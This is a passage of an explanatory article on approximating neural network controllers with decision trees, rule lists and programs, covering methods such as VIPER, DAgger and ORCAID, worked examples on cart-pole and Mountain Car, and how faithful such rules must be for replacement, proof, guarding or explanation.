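# Rule-based approximations of neural controllers: can they support verification and trust in autonomous systems?

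## What is a rule-based approximation of a neural controller, and what is it for?

A rule-based approximation of a neural controller is a set of if-then rules, usually arranged as a decision tree, that imitates a neural network controlling a vehicle, an aircraft or a robot. Engineers build such rules because people can read them and mathematical tools can check them, both of which are hard with the network itself. The rules have four possible uses. They can control the machine in place of the network, stand in for the network in a safety proof, act as a safeguard while the network runs, or help people understand the network. How closely they have to match the network depends on the use.

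### A controller small enough to read

Cart-pole is a standard control exercise in which a controller has to keep a pole hinged to a cart from falling as the cart moves along a track. At every step the controller receives the state, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from upright and the speed at which that angle is changing. It then outputs an action, which is a push to the left or to the right. A controller is a function from states to actions. In reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial, error and reward, it is usually called a "policy". In the version that *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the controller receives one point for each step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. The total over a run is its return.

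The cart, pole and controller form a closed loop, in which each push changes the state and the new state determines the next push. This makes the controller harder to imitate, because one wrong push leads to a slightly different state, where the imitation may choose the wrong push again. After a while, the cart can end up somewhere the original controller would never have taken it.

A modest neural network for this task might have one hidden layer of 64 units between the four inputs and the two possible actions. That makes 450 adjustable numbers (4 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 2 + 2), none of which means much alone. A hand-written rule quoted in *CDT* (2020), a paper on a compact kind of decision tree, does the same job with one test:

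```
Is 3 × (pole angle) + (angular velocity) greater than 0?
   yes -> push right
   no  -> push left
```

Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is swinging back to the left at 0.10 radians per second. The sum is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the rule gives a push to the right. If the pole leans only 0.02 radians and is swinging back at the same speed, the sum is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the push goes left. The pole still leans right, but it is already swinging back fast and needs to be slowed.

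This is a decision tree with three nodes. The test is an internal node, the two actions are leaves, and each path from top to bottom is one if-then rule. Trees this small can also be extracted from a trained network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) applied their extraction algorithm, VIPER, to a network that kept the pole up while moving the cart to the right. A three-node tree achieved the full return of 200, the same as the network.

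Most trees test one variable at a time. An oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold, as the cart-pole rule does. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) prefer oblique trees because one slanted cut can replace many single-variable tests. They also put a small linear formula in each leaf, so that the rules can output a graded force or acceleration instead of a choice between left and right. The drawback is that the reader has to make sense of weighted sums.

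Decision trees become harder to read as they grow. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) calls a tree "simulatable" if it is small enough for a person to hold in mind all at once, while a larger tree may only be "decomposable" into parts that make sense separately. For a task in which the controller must swing up a hanging pole before balancing it, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes its tree as possibly too large to interpret exactly, though a reader can still follow its parts.

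### Agreement, faithfulness, plausibility and proof

A simpler model built to imitate another model is a surrogate. The obvious way to judge one is to feed both models the same states and count how often they choose the same action. That share is the agreement rate, and many papers call it "fidelity". *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* gives the general form, for a readable model $f_W$, a network $f_B$ and a test set $X$:

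$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[\ell(f_W(x), f_B(x))\right]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ, this is the agreement rate. Accuracy is different because it compares a model with the right answer, not with the network. Performance is also different, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure it as the surrogate's return divided by the network's. A tree can achieve the same return as the network with different pushes. It can also match the network in 99 states out of 100 and still drop the pole if the remaining state is critical, meaning that a single wrong action there causes failure.

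Faithfulness here means how accurately the surrogate represents what the network does in all the situations for which someone relies on it, and what basis there is for believing so. A high count of matching actions is not enough to establish it. Plausibility is only how convincing an explanation seems to people, and a plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. For example, "the network pushes towards the side to which the pole leans" will seem right to anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand. But suppose the network behaves like the rule above. When the pole leans 0.02 radians right and is swinging back at 0.10, the network pushes left, while the explanation predicts a push to the right. The explanation may well agree with the network in most sampled states, but it leaves out how the push depends on the pole's speed.

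Sampling cannot settle such questions, because the states of a physical system form a continuum. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input or starting state in a given set. For cart-pole, the set might be all starting states in which each of the four numbers lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the property might be that the pole never tips beyond some angle. A common method is to find an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the invariant contains no unsafe state, a system that starts inside it stays safe. Any such proof applies only to the particular controller and physics model used in it.

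### Four uses, and what is running in each

A toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball off the bottom of the screen, shows how the uses differ. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play it and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in test games. An automated solver then found a flaw in the tree. If play begins with the ball close to one side of the screen, the paddle can jitter back and forth and let the ball through. The network did not fail from that start, but Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

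If the rules replace the network, then the tree is what runs, and the network was only a teacher. The flaw is a real flaw in the real controller and somebody has to mend it. Bastani and colleagues did so by adding a node at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the troublesome region, after which the solver proved that the tree never loses. Whether the network would have done the same is irrelevant to that proof. Replacement needs rules that are safe and that do the task well, and copying the network is merely a convenient way to get them. Convenient, because trees are hard to train directly: on cart-pole, a method that learned a tree without such a teacher had reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 training runs. (There is one catch. If a manufacturer has already gathered test hours with the network and wants to count them in favour of the tree, faithfulness matters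 again.)

In a proof by proxy, the network controls the system and the rules are used only for verification. Someone proves a property of the rules and infers that the network has it too. The repaired Pong tree is very little help by itself here, because the proof that it never loses doesn't cover the network, which might lose from a position nobody has tried. The inference is valid only if the rules match the network in every state the proof covers, or if someone can bound how far the two differ and show that the property still holds despite the difference.

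Guarding deploys the network together with a verified component, known as a shield. The network proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it would take the system out of its safe set. The shield must correctly identify which states of the cart and pole still allow a recovery. It does not need to resemble the network, and a shield that copied the network perfectly would be useless because it would never overrule an action. How closely the shield matches the network affects how often it interferes, and so how well the machine does its task, but safety does not depend on the match.

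When the rules serve as an explanation, the network runs and a person reads the rules to learn what it will do. That person might be an engineer looking for faults, an operator deciding when to take over, or an official applying a transparency requirement such as the EU AI Act's. Someone who studied the unrepaired Pong tree would expect problems near the edge of the screen, where the network had shown none, and would get no warning of faults that only the network has. A rule can also mislead by being correct where the network is wrong, since the network is, as *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* points out, almost certainly not optimal. Such a rule makes the tree a better replacement for the network but a less accurate explanation of it.

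So replacement and guarding can be safe even with unfaithful rules, but proof by proxy and explanation require faithful ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites an argument that saliency maps, pictures of which inputs most influenced a network, should be used for exploration rather than explanation in reinforcement learning. Rules of middling faithfulness can reasonably be used the same way, to suggest ideas that are then tested on the network itself.

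### From rule extraction to flight control

The idea predates today's deep networks. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates inputs, records a trained network's answers and grows a decision tree from them. Ordinary tree learning has few examples left deep in the tree, but TREPAN can always generate more. On four classification tasks, the trees matched the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik wanted to explain the networks because, they argued, designers and users must understand how a system reaches its decisions to be confident in it. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) then applied TREPAN to a network that controlled elevators, an early example of extracting a tree from a neural controller.

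In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun wanted rules that provably match the network. His network had learned the geometry of a robot arm from 8,192 examples, and the rules were to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit its table. The method starts from one position and widens the permitted range of each joint for as long as it can prove that the network's answer stays the same. One rule, which classed a position as safe if the second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, covered 17.1% of all configurations. But near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, each rule covered only a tiny region, and 10,000 rules together still covered only 84.4% of the space. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for networks in general: "Neural networks are their own best description."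 His method also proves only that the rules match the network, so if the network had the table's height slightly wrong, the rules would have it wrong too.

Verification of a safety-critical controller became the explicit aim in 2004, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application*, a paper by Darrah, Taylor and Skias for the FLAIRS artificial intelligence conference. They worked on a flight control system that NASA, Boeing and others had developed and flown on a modified F-15. One of the system's networks kept learning during flight so that the aircraft could adapt to damage such as a failed actuator. This network estimated coefficients that describe how the aircraft responds, which the flight control system used, but it did not move the control surfaces itself.

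This network divides its input space into cells. For each cell, the extraction method finds the smallest and largest value of every input among the training points that fell inside, then joins these ranges with "and". One resulting rule is roughly that if the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 (presumably feet), and the angles of attack and sideslip are within narrow bands, then a certain pitch coefficient is between 0.346 and 0.409.

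The authors hoped that such rules would help with verification and validation, which check that software meets its specification and suits its purpose. An engineer could compare the input ranges in the rules with those in the requirements document. A rule whose range included Mach zero would expose a badly initialised network, since the aircraft never flies at that speed. Comparing neighbouring rules would show whether the coefficients change smoothly across the flight envelope. A model checker, a program that searches a formal model for violations of a property, might examine the rules automatically. They wrote that extraction would at least give "some sense of confidence" that the network would behave as intended. Taylor and Darrah (2005) went further in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation of neural networks*, arguing that rule extraction itself fits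 the definition of a formal method because it uses formal logic to put the network into a form that people can examine more completely.

In all of this work the network flew, and the rules were used only on the ground, as a proxy in proofs or as an explanation. There was little evidence that the rules matched the network. Darrah and colleagues reported 82% agreement between the two on a textbook set of 150 iris flowers. For the flight data they gave no figure and said that the rules' accuracy was harder to determine. The rules they printed also leave gaps. One stops at Mach 0.7738 and the next begins at 0.77404, so none of the three printed rules applies at Mach 0.7739, though the network still produces an output. The researchers knew that their boxes only roughly matched the network's cells, and expected that exact descriptions might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

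If a network keeps learning in flight, rules extracted from it describe it at only one moment. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes NASA's 2006 tests, in which a network changed the aircraft's handling in real time while engineers injected failures through the flight controls. Darrah and colleagues proposed repeating the extraction as the network adapts, so any check on the rules would need repeating too.

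## How are rules extracted from a neural controller?

The simplest method is plain imitation. The network controls the machine for a number of runs, a program records every state together with the action that the network chose, and a tree-fitting algorithm turns the recording into rules. The usual algorithm is CART. It tries every test of the form "is this variable below that threshold?", keeps the test that best separates the actions, and then repeats the search on each side of that test. None of this depends on the network's inner structure, so it works with any controller that gives an answer when queried. (Exact conversion into a tree also exists for some networks, but it needs access to the weights.)

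### Why a close copy fails in the closed loop

The recording holds only states that the network visits, but the small errors that build up in a closed loop take the rules to other states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect. If a run lasts $T$ steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the imitation departs from its teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the teacher visits, then the imitation's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because the imitation makes a first mistake during the run with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. It may then reach states that the teacher never visited, where it has no training data, and go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

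For a cart-pole run of 200 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 means that the imitation agrees with the network in 99.9% of the states the network visits. If mistakes stayed isolated, the expected loss would be 0.2 steps per run, but the bound allows 200² × 0.001 = 40 steps. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, so an imitation does this badly on some tasks.

More recordings of the same kind don't help much. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human player. With plain imitation, adding laps did not improve the controller, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to imitate a near-optimal planning program kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so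 the data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

### DAgger: labelling the states that the tree visits

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). When it is used to train a tree, the first round is plain imitation. In the second round, the new tree controls the machine, and the algorithm labels each state the machine reaches with the action the network would have taken there. It then adds these labelled states to the data from the first round, and CART fits a new tree to all the data. After repeating this for some number of rounds, the algorithm returns the tree that does best in validation.

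In cart-pole, a first tree might let the pole lean further than the network would. The second round's data would then contain many leaning poles, each labeled with the push the network would use to right it. On the floating kart track, the controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

Labelling this much data is tedious for a human teacher, but a neural network can answer millions of queries with little computation, so DAgger is well suited to rule extraction. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN also took advantage of easy querying in the 1990s, though for classification, where one answer has no effect on the next input. DAgger also needs somewhere to run bad controllers, because the early trees will crash, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on an aircraft. Ross and colleagues let the teacher take some of the actions in the early rounds and reduce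 its share over time. In the Mario game, halving the teacher's share each round gave slightly better results than withdrawing the teacher after the first round (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long), probably because a controller left to itself filled the data with near-identical pictures of Mario stuck in one place.

DAgger also improves the guarantee. If an imitation disagrees with its teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the imitation visits, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 5$, the bound for the 200-step example falls from 40 to 1. But in a critical state, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ can be as large as $T$,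 which brings the bound back to 40. DAgger gives every disagreement the same weight, regardless of its consequences.

### VIPER: concentrating on the states that matter

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues used for the cart-pole and Pong trees described above, adds a measure of what is at stake in each state. It needs two quantities from reinforcement learning. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network makes every later decision. $V(s)$ is the same total when the network makes the first decision too. In outline, the algorithm is:

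```
Input: network π*, its Q-values, number of rounds N, runs per round M

1  D  <- empty dataset;  π_0 <- π*
2  for i = 1 to N:
3      run π_(i-1) M times; pair each visited state s with the action π*(s)
4      add these pairs to D
5      D' <- resample D, with chances proportional to V(s) - min_a Q(s,a)
6      π_i <- decision tree fitted to D' by CART
7  return the best of π_1 ... π_N in cross-validation
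```

Line 1 starts with the network in control, so the first pass through line 3 collects the same data as plain imitation. From the second round on, line 3 runs the latest tree and takes the labels from the network, as in DAgger, and line 4 pools the results. Line 5 is new and weights each state by $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in $s$ instead of the network's. States where the choice barely matters have weights close to zero and rarely enter the new dataset $D'$, while states where the wrong action ends the run appear many times. Line 6 can use unmodified CART because errors in important states already count for more. Line 7 is necessary because the trees don't improve steadily from round to round, so the last one may not be the best.

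Suppose that $D$ holds 100 states from cart-pole runs. The values here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| State of the pole | Number in $D$ | Future reward after the network's push | Future reward after the other push | Weight | Expected share of $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly upright | 90 | 190 | 189 | 1 | 18.4% |
| Leaning | 8 | 185 | 175 | 10 | 16.3% |
| About to fall | 2 | 180 | 20 | 160 | 65.3% |

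The weights add up to 90 × 1 + 8 × 10 + 2 × 160 = 490, and the two states in which the pole is about to fall account for 320 of that. Suppose one small tree is wrong only in those two states, so it agrees with the network 98% of the time, while a second is wrong in twelve of the nearly upright states and agrees 88% of the time. Plain imitation and DAgger both select the first tree. On the resampled data, the first tree is wrong 65.3% of the time (320 ÷ 490) and the second 2.4% (12 ÷ 490), so VIPER selects the second, the one that keeps the pole up.

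With only two actions, the worst action is the only wrong one, so the weight equals the loss from a mistake. With three or more, the weight is an upper limit on that loss, since the tree may choose an action that is wrong but not the worst.

Some networks, such as deep Q-networks, directly estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action and pick the action with the largest value. Others output only a probability for each action, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. A state in which the network gives one push a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01 then has a weight of ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6, while a 60–40 split gives about 0.4. The weight therefore measures the network's confidence, which can be high even when the choice hardly matters and low when it matters a great deal. The substitution is justified in a version of reinforcement learning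 that rewards randomness as well as success, but it is only a rough guide for networks trained in other ways.

VIPER's weighting makes its rules better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it. The weighting lets the rules differ from the network in states where agreement does not increase reward, but those are the states that someone needs to know about to predict what the network will do in ordinary conditions.

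Extracting rules for several agents that must cooperate poses a further problem. The straightforward extension of single-agent extraction produces each agent's tree while networks control the other agents, so each tree learns to work with networks that will later be replaced by trees. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead grows the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before adding a test to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each recorded state, and discards the state if too few of them would act correctly. The idea is that an agent gains little from making the right move if its partners make the wrong one.

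### What VIPER's guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a general version of their method, which they call Q-DAgger. Let $J$ be the cost of a controller, meaning its expected return with the sign reversed. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the controllers $\hat{\pi}$ produced over the $N$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

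where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average weighted error of the best single controller of the permitted kind, measured on the states visited in all the rounds. The last term is a remainder that does not grow with $T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor $u$ from DAgger's bound has disappeared. It survives inside $\varepsilon_N$, because the weights are large wherever mistakes are costly, but there it does harm only if the controller actually makes mistakes in those states. DAgger's bound charges the full $u$ for every mistake.

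They use a corridor to illustrate the difference between counting disagreements and weighting them. With numbers filled in, the corridor has 19 cells, and the neural controller, or teacher, starts in the middle. A door in the second-to-last cell on the left leads to a reward of 30. Reaching the right-hand end earns 29.5, and reaching the left-hand end earns nothing. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. An imitation that always goes left matches the teacher at every step except the last, where it misses the door, and it earns nothing. An imitation that always goes right disagrees with the teacher nearly everywhere but earns 29.5, so the weighted loss favours it even though a count of disagreements favours the first imitation.

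The theorem assumes the network's true Q-values, but a trained network supplies only estimates. It also requires on the order of $\ell_{max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$ rounds, where $\ell_{max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss and $T$ is the number of steps in the task. For a 200-step task in which a mistake can lose all 200 points, 200² × 200² is 1.6 billion rounds before constants. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games each to extract their Atari Pong tree.

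More importantly, the theorem does not strictly apply to trees. DAgger and Q-DAgger rely on results from online learning, which studies learners that must commit to a choice each round before they see the loss. The proofs need a learner with no regret, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well on average as the best fixed choice made with hindsight. Such learners exist when the loss is convex in the controller's parameters, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point. A tree's loss is not convex, because as a test's threshold moves, the loss stays constant until the threshold passes a data point and then jumps. CART departs further from the theorem's assumptions because it chooses tests one at a time and never reconsiders them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm with the required guarantee exists for trees, and they describe VIPER's tree-fitting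 step as a heuristic.

So the mathematics gives a reason to weight by stakes, but the case for VIPER's trees has to come from testing or verifying the finished tree. Experiments support the weighting. On Atari Pong, VIPER matched DAgger's returns with trees roughly a tenth of the size. Even where the bound holds, it limits only the average loss of return over runs. It doesn't rule out failure from a particular starting state, and a tree that satisfies it can still differ from the network in most states, as in the corridor example.

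### ORCAID: rules for graded actions

VIPER's trees output one of a short list of actions, but steering angles, thrusts and torques vary continuously. Two controllers with continuous outputs will almost never produce exactly the same number, so the natural way to compare them is by the squared difference between their outputs, not by counting matches. VIPER's weight is also harder to compute for these controllers, because computing it requires finding the worst of infinitely many actions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID, published in July 2026, for controllers with continuous outputs, and it does not use Q-values.

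ORCAID first runs the network and records the states it visits, with every continuous variable scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A controller spends most of its time in a few places, such as near the starting position, and a formula fitted to the raw recording would mostly describe those. ORCAID therefore groups the visited states into clusters and keeps only the centre of each. To generate each training state, it picks a centre at random, adds random noise (with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the main experiments) and queries the network at the resulting point. The data then cover states near the network's usual paths, where a slightly inaccurate imitation is likely to end up. Sampling the whole state space would be more thorough, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten values per variable has 100 points for a system with two variables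 and 10¹⁷ for the simulated running robot Half Cheetah, which has 17. One drawback of the noise is that it disturbs each variable independently, so some of the generated states may be physically impossible, and any accuracy the rules gain there is useless.

Next, ORCAID builds an oblique tree with a linear formula in each leaf. It fits a formula to all the data and stops there if the error is small enough. Otherwise, it looks for a slanted cut that lets a separate formula fit well on each side. With two variables, it draws a line through two randomly chosen data points, fits a formula on each side and records the combined error. It does this many times and keeps the line with the lowest error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the line by mutating and recombining candidates. ORCAID then repeats the procedure on each side of the cut. With more variables, it first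 compresses the data to the main directions in which the states vary and draws planes instead of lines. It also deletes any variable from a leaf's formula if removing it hardly increases the error.

In the third stage, ORCAID merges leaves that cover neighbouring regions if they can share one formula without much loss of accuracy, and it repeats this until no pair qualifies. One of its criteria accepts a merger if the error in each part rises by less than 5%. A logical simplification then removes tests that no longer affect the output.

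Finally, ORCAID repeats the whole process in a DAgger loop. The current rules control the system, and the network supplies its own action for each visited state. Unlike the original DAgger, ORCAID keeps only the states in which the two actions differ greatly. For an action that ranges from −1 to 1, the published threshold requires a difference of more than 1, or half the full range. This filter keeps the dataset small and focuses the next round on large errors, but it leaves out many moderate disagreements. The loop ends when no large disagreements remain or when another round lowers the return.

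The extra search makes ORCAID slower than fitting an ordinary tree. Half Cheetah took about 30 minutes instead of 15 seconds, and the simplest task took 20 seconds instead of 5. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a lower error on test states did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations compound over a run. DAgger was meant to solve this problem, but the loop evidently only reduces it. ORCAID has no equivalent of VIPER's weight, so an error of a given size counts the same in a critical state as in any other.

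### A two-rule controller for Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which a car at the bottom of a valley has to climb a hill, and must first build up enough energy to do so. The controller sees the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and outputs an acceleration, positive to the right and negative to the left. From a network trained on this task, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted the following rules:

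```
Rule 1:  if c0 or c2 or c3     ->  acceleration = 0.8x + 0.4
Rule 2:  if none of them holds ->  acceleration = 0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9
```

The conditions $c_0$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are linear inequalities in position and velocity. The original tree had a fourth condition, $c_1$, which divided the region where $c_0$ holds into two leaves. After merging, both leaves had the same formula, so $c_1$ no longer affected the output and was removed.

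For a car with a scaled position of 0.4 and a scaled velocity of 0.3, Rule 1 applies if any of the three conditions holds and gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.72, a strong acceleration to the right. If none holds, Rule 2 gives 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.81, a strong acceleration to the left.

The rules also allow a check that would be hard to make on the network. Both variables lie between 0 and 1, so Rule 1 can only produce values from 0.4 to 1.2, and Rule 2 only values from −1.4 to −0.3. Rule 1 always drives the car to the right and Rule 2 always to the left, so the controller never coasts, and the three inequalities alone determine which way it pushes. Sensible inequalities would mostly drive the car the way it is already moving, to build momentum. A reader can test this by drawing the three boundaries on a graph of position against velocity. Because velocity is scaled, 0 means the fastest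 movement to the left, and a stationary car has a value of about 0.5 if the scale is symmetrical.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the controller's size as 16: five coefficients in the conditions, six uses of a condition in a rule, and five numbers in the two formulas. The controller matched the network's performance.

### Searching for programs

A decision tree uses only the current state, while a program can also use past readings and contain components that engineers already know. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracted programs from a network that drove a simulated racing car.

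The method starts with a sketch, a grammar written by a person that fixes the program's general form but not its details. For the racing car, the sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller, a type widely used in industry, adds up three terms: how far a reading is from its target, how far off it has been recently, and how fast it is changing. The search then chose the conditions for switching and all the numbers.

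The search keeps one current program. In each round it lists programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers, and moves to the one whose outputs come closest to the network's on a stored set of driving histories. It then lets the current program drive a lap, labels each moment with the network's action and adds the result to the stored set, a step that Verma and colleagues modelled on DAgger. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. The program for the accelerator, lightly rewritten, was:

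```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target - current engine speed)
             + 0.01  × (sum of the last five differences from the target)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed - current engine speed)
```

If the engine speed has held steady at 0.42 and the car is on the centre line, the first term is 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.079, the second is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 and the third is zero. The total is 0.080, so the car speeds up gently. Away from the centre line, the same engine speed gives −0.080, and the car slows down. The program uses only two of the 29 sensor readings that the network received.

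Verma and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they removed either the DAgger-like step or the sketch, twelve hours of search found no program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program for the easier track that took about twice as long per lap, and none for the harder one. The failure without the DAgger-like step shows for readable programs what Ross and colleagues had shown for linear controllers. The failure without the sketch means that much of the driving knowledge came from the person who wrote it. The method has much less information to work with when nobody knows in advance what a good controller looks like.

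Later work combines the two families. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two examples, PROPEL and INTERPRETER. One version of PROPEL searches for programs, and another fits trees as VIPER does. INTERPRETER, a 2024 method, extracts an oblique tree and turns it into an editable Python program. Other researchers synthesise a program together with a proof of its safety, mainly to guard a network.

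### Rule lists, fuzzy rules and optimal trees

If-then rules can also be learned directly from examples, without building a tree. *Synthesising RL Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) extends CN2, an older algorithm that does this, and applies it to a controller that plays a Mario game. Often several actions are equally good in a state, and the extended algorithm accepts any of them as correct, so it can choose whichever one makes the rules simpler. VIPER gets a similar effect by giving such states almost no weight, though it still labels each one with a single action. The extended algorithm first produces a small set of rules that gives an overview of the controller, then refines them where performance requires it.

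Fuzzy rules replace sharp thresholds with degrees. Under a sharp rule, a car might brake whenever the gap ahead is below 30 metres, so it would act differently at 29.9 and 30.1 metres. In a fuzzy system, a gap of 25 metres might count as "short" to a degree of 0.7 and as "long" to a degree of 0.3. The rule "if the gap is short, brake" then outweighs "if the gap is long, keep speed". Nageshrao, Costa and Filev (2019) fitted if-then rules to a driving agent in *Interpretable Approximation of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent as a Set of If-Then Rules*. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues class this as a fuzzy-rule method and note that it handles only discrete actions. Fuzzy rules resemble the way people talk about driving, and they avoid abrupt changes at a boundary. But several rules usually apply at once, so the action depends on how the system combines them. If it sums the degrees, a third rule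 that favours keeping speed to a degree of 0.6 would reverse the decision to brake, even though the braking rule is unchanged.

All the tree methods above build their trees by heuristics. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, instead finds the best possible tree of a given depth for a given dataset. He formulates the choice of tests and leaf formulas as a single optimisation problem and uses a solver that can guarantee the optimum. The teacher in his study was a model predictive controller, which recalculates the best course of action at every step, but the method needs only pairs of states and actions, so it could also learn from a network. The controller regulated a chemical reactor by adjusting the inflow, and the only state variable was the concentration in the tank. Fifty evenly spaced samples covered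 its whole range, so there was no need for DAgger. The solver took 3.4 seconds to find a tree with four leaves, each containing a nonlinear formula. The tree's average error on test data was 0.06, compared with 1.87 for an ordinary tree of the same depth. Even this small problem involved 1,615 variables and 3,662 constraints, so a system with many state variables and thousands of samples would be far harder to solve.

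An optimal tree is not necessarily a readable one. At concentrations of 0.69 and above, the original controller simply sets the inflow to 75 litres per minute. For that region the solver returned

$$71.983 + 1.088\,e^{x} - 0.407\,x^2e^{x} + 0.421\,x e^{1/x}$$

At concentrations of 0.69, 0.8 and 0.9, this expression is within 0.01 of 75. Mitrai attributes its odd form to several solutions being equally good and to how he weighted simplicity against accuracy. The formula approximates the controller very well, but a reader would have to plot it to discover that it is effectively constant.

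## How large do the rules become, and what performance is lost?

On simple tasks, a handful of rules can earn as much as the network. The number of rules grows quickly with the difficulty of the task, and on simulated robots even thousands of parameters can fall well short. Bastani and colleagues reported these results for VIPER in 2018:

| Task | State variables | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
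|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 5 | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 8 | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half Cheetah | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Half Cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves. At one rule per line and 50 lines per page, it would fill 98 pages, and its reward is still 4% lower than the network's. For Atari Pong, the reported number of variables is seven, but eight are listed.

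The last small gain in performance can require a much larger tree. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 31 nodes to draw level with the opponent, 127 to score 20, and 769 to reach the perfect score of 21. Plain DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same three results. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are smaller because the algorithm concentrates on critical states.

Later evidence suggests that the tenfold saving may depend on the setup. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of equal size scored about the same in Atari Pong with or without VIPER's weighting. They suggest that the network's Q-values may have been poor estimates, or that the weighting matters less when trees are oblique or limited by number of leaves instead of depth.

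### ORCAID on nine tasks

A tree with a fixed number in each leaf can only approximate smooth control in steps. If the right force rises steadily from −1 to 1 as a pole's angle changes, the tree needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.05 of it, while a single linear formula gives it exactly. ORCAID uses such formulas. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared it with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older algorithm whose rules combine single-variable tests with linear formulas. They ran all three methods in a DAgger loop. The table shows averages over nine runs, with returns as percentages of the network's return.

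| Task | ORCAID: size | Return | Ordinary tree: size | Return | Cubist: size | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 24 | 98% | 185 | 99% | 49 | 97% |
| Pendulum | 59 | 92% | 1,625 | 93% | 250 | 95% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 19 | 84% | 848 | 85% | 27 | 82% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 146 | 103% | 4,147 | 5% | 1,595 | 69% |
| Lunar Lander | 316 | 90% | 4,099 | 39% | 1,161 | 88% |
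| Swimmer | 62 | 90% | 2,384 | 95% | 2,761 | 101% |
| Reacher | 457 | 80% | 3,328 | 56% | 4,820 | 81% |
| Hopper | 720 | 89% | 4,238 | 17% | 850 | 86% |
| Half Cheetah | 3,215 | 78% | 6,032 | 47% | 7,500 | 85% |

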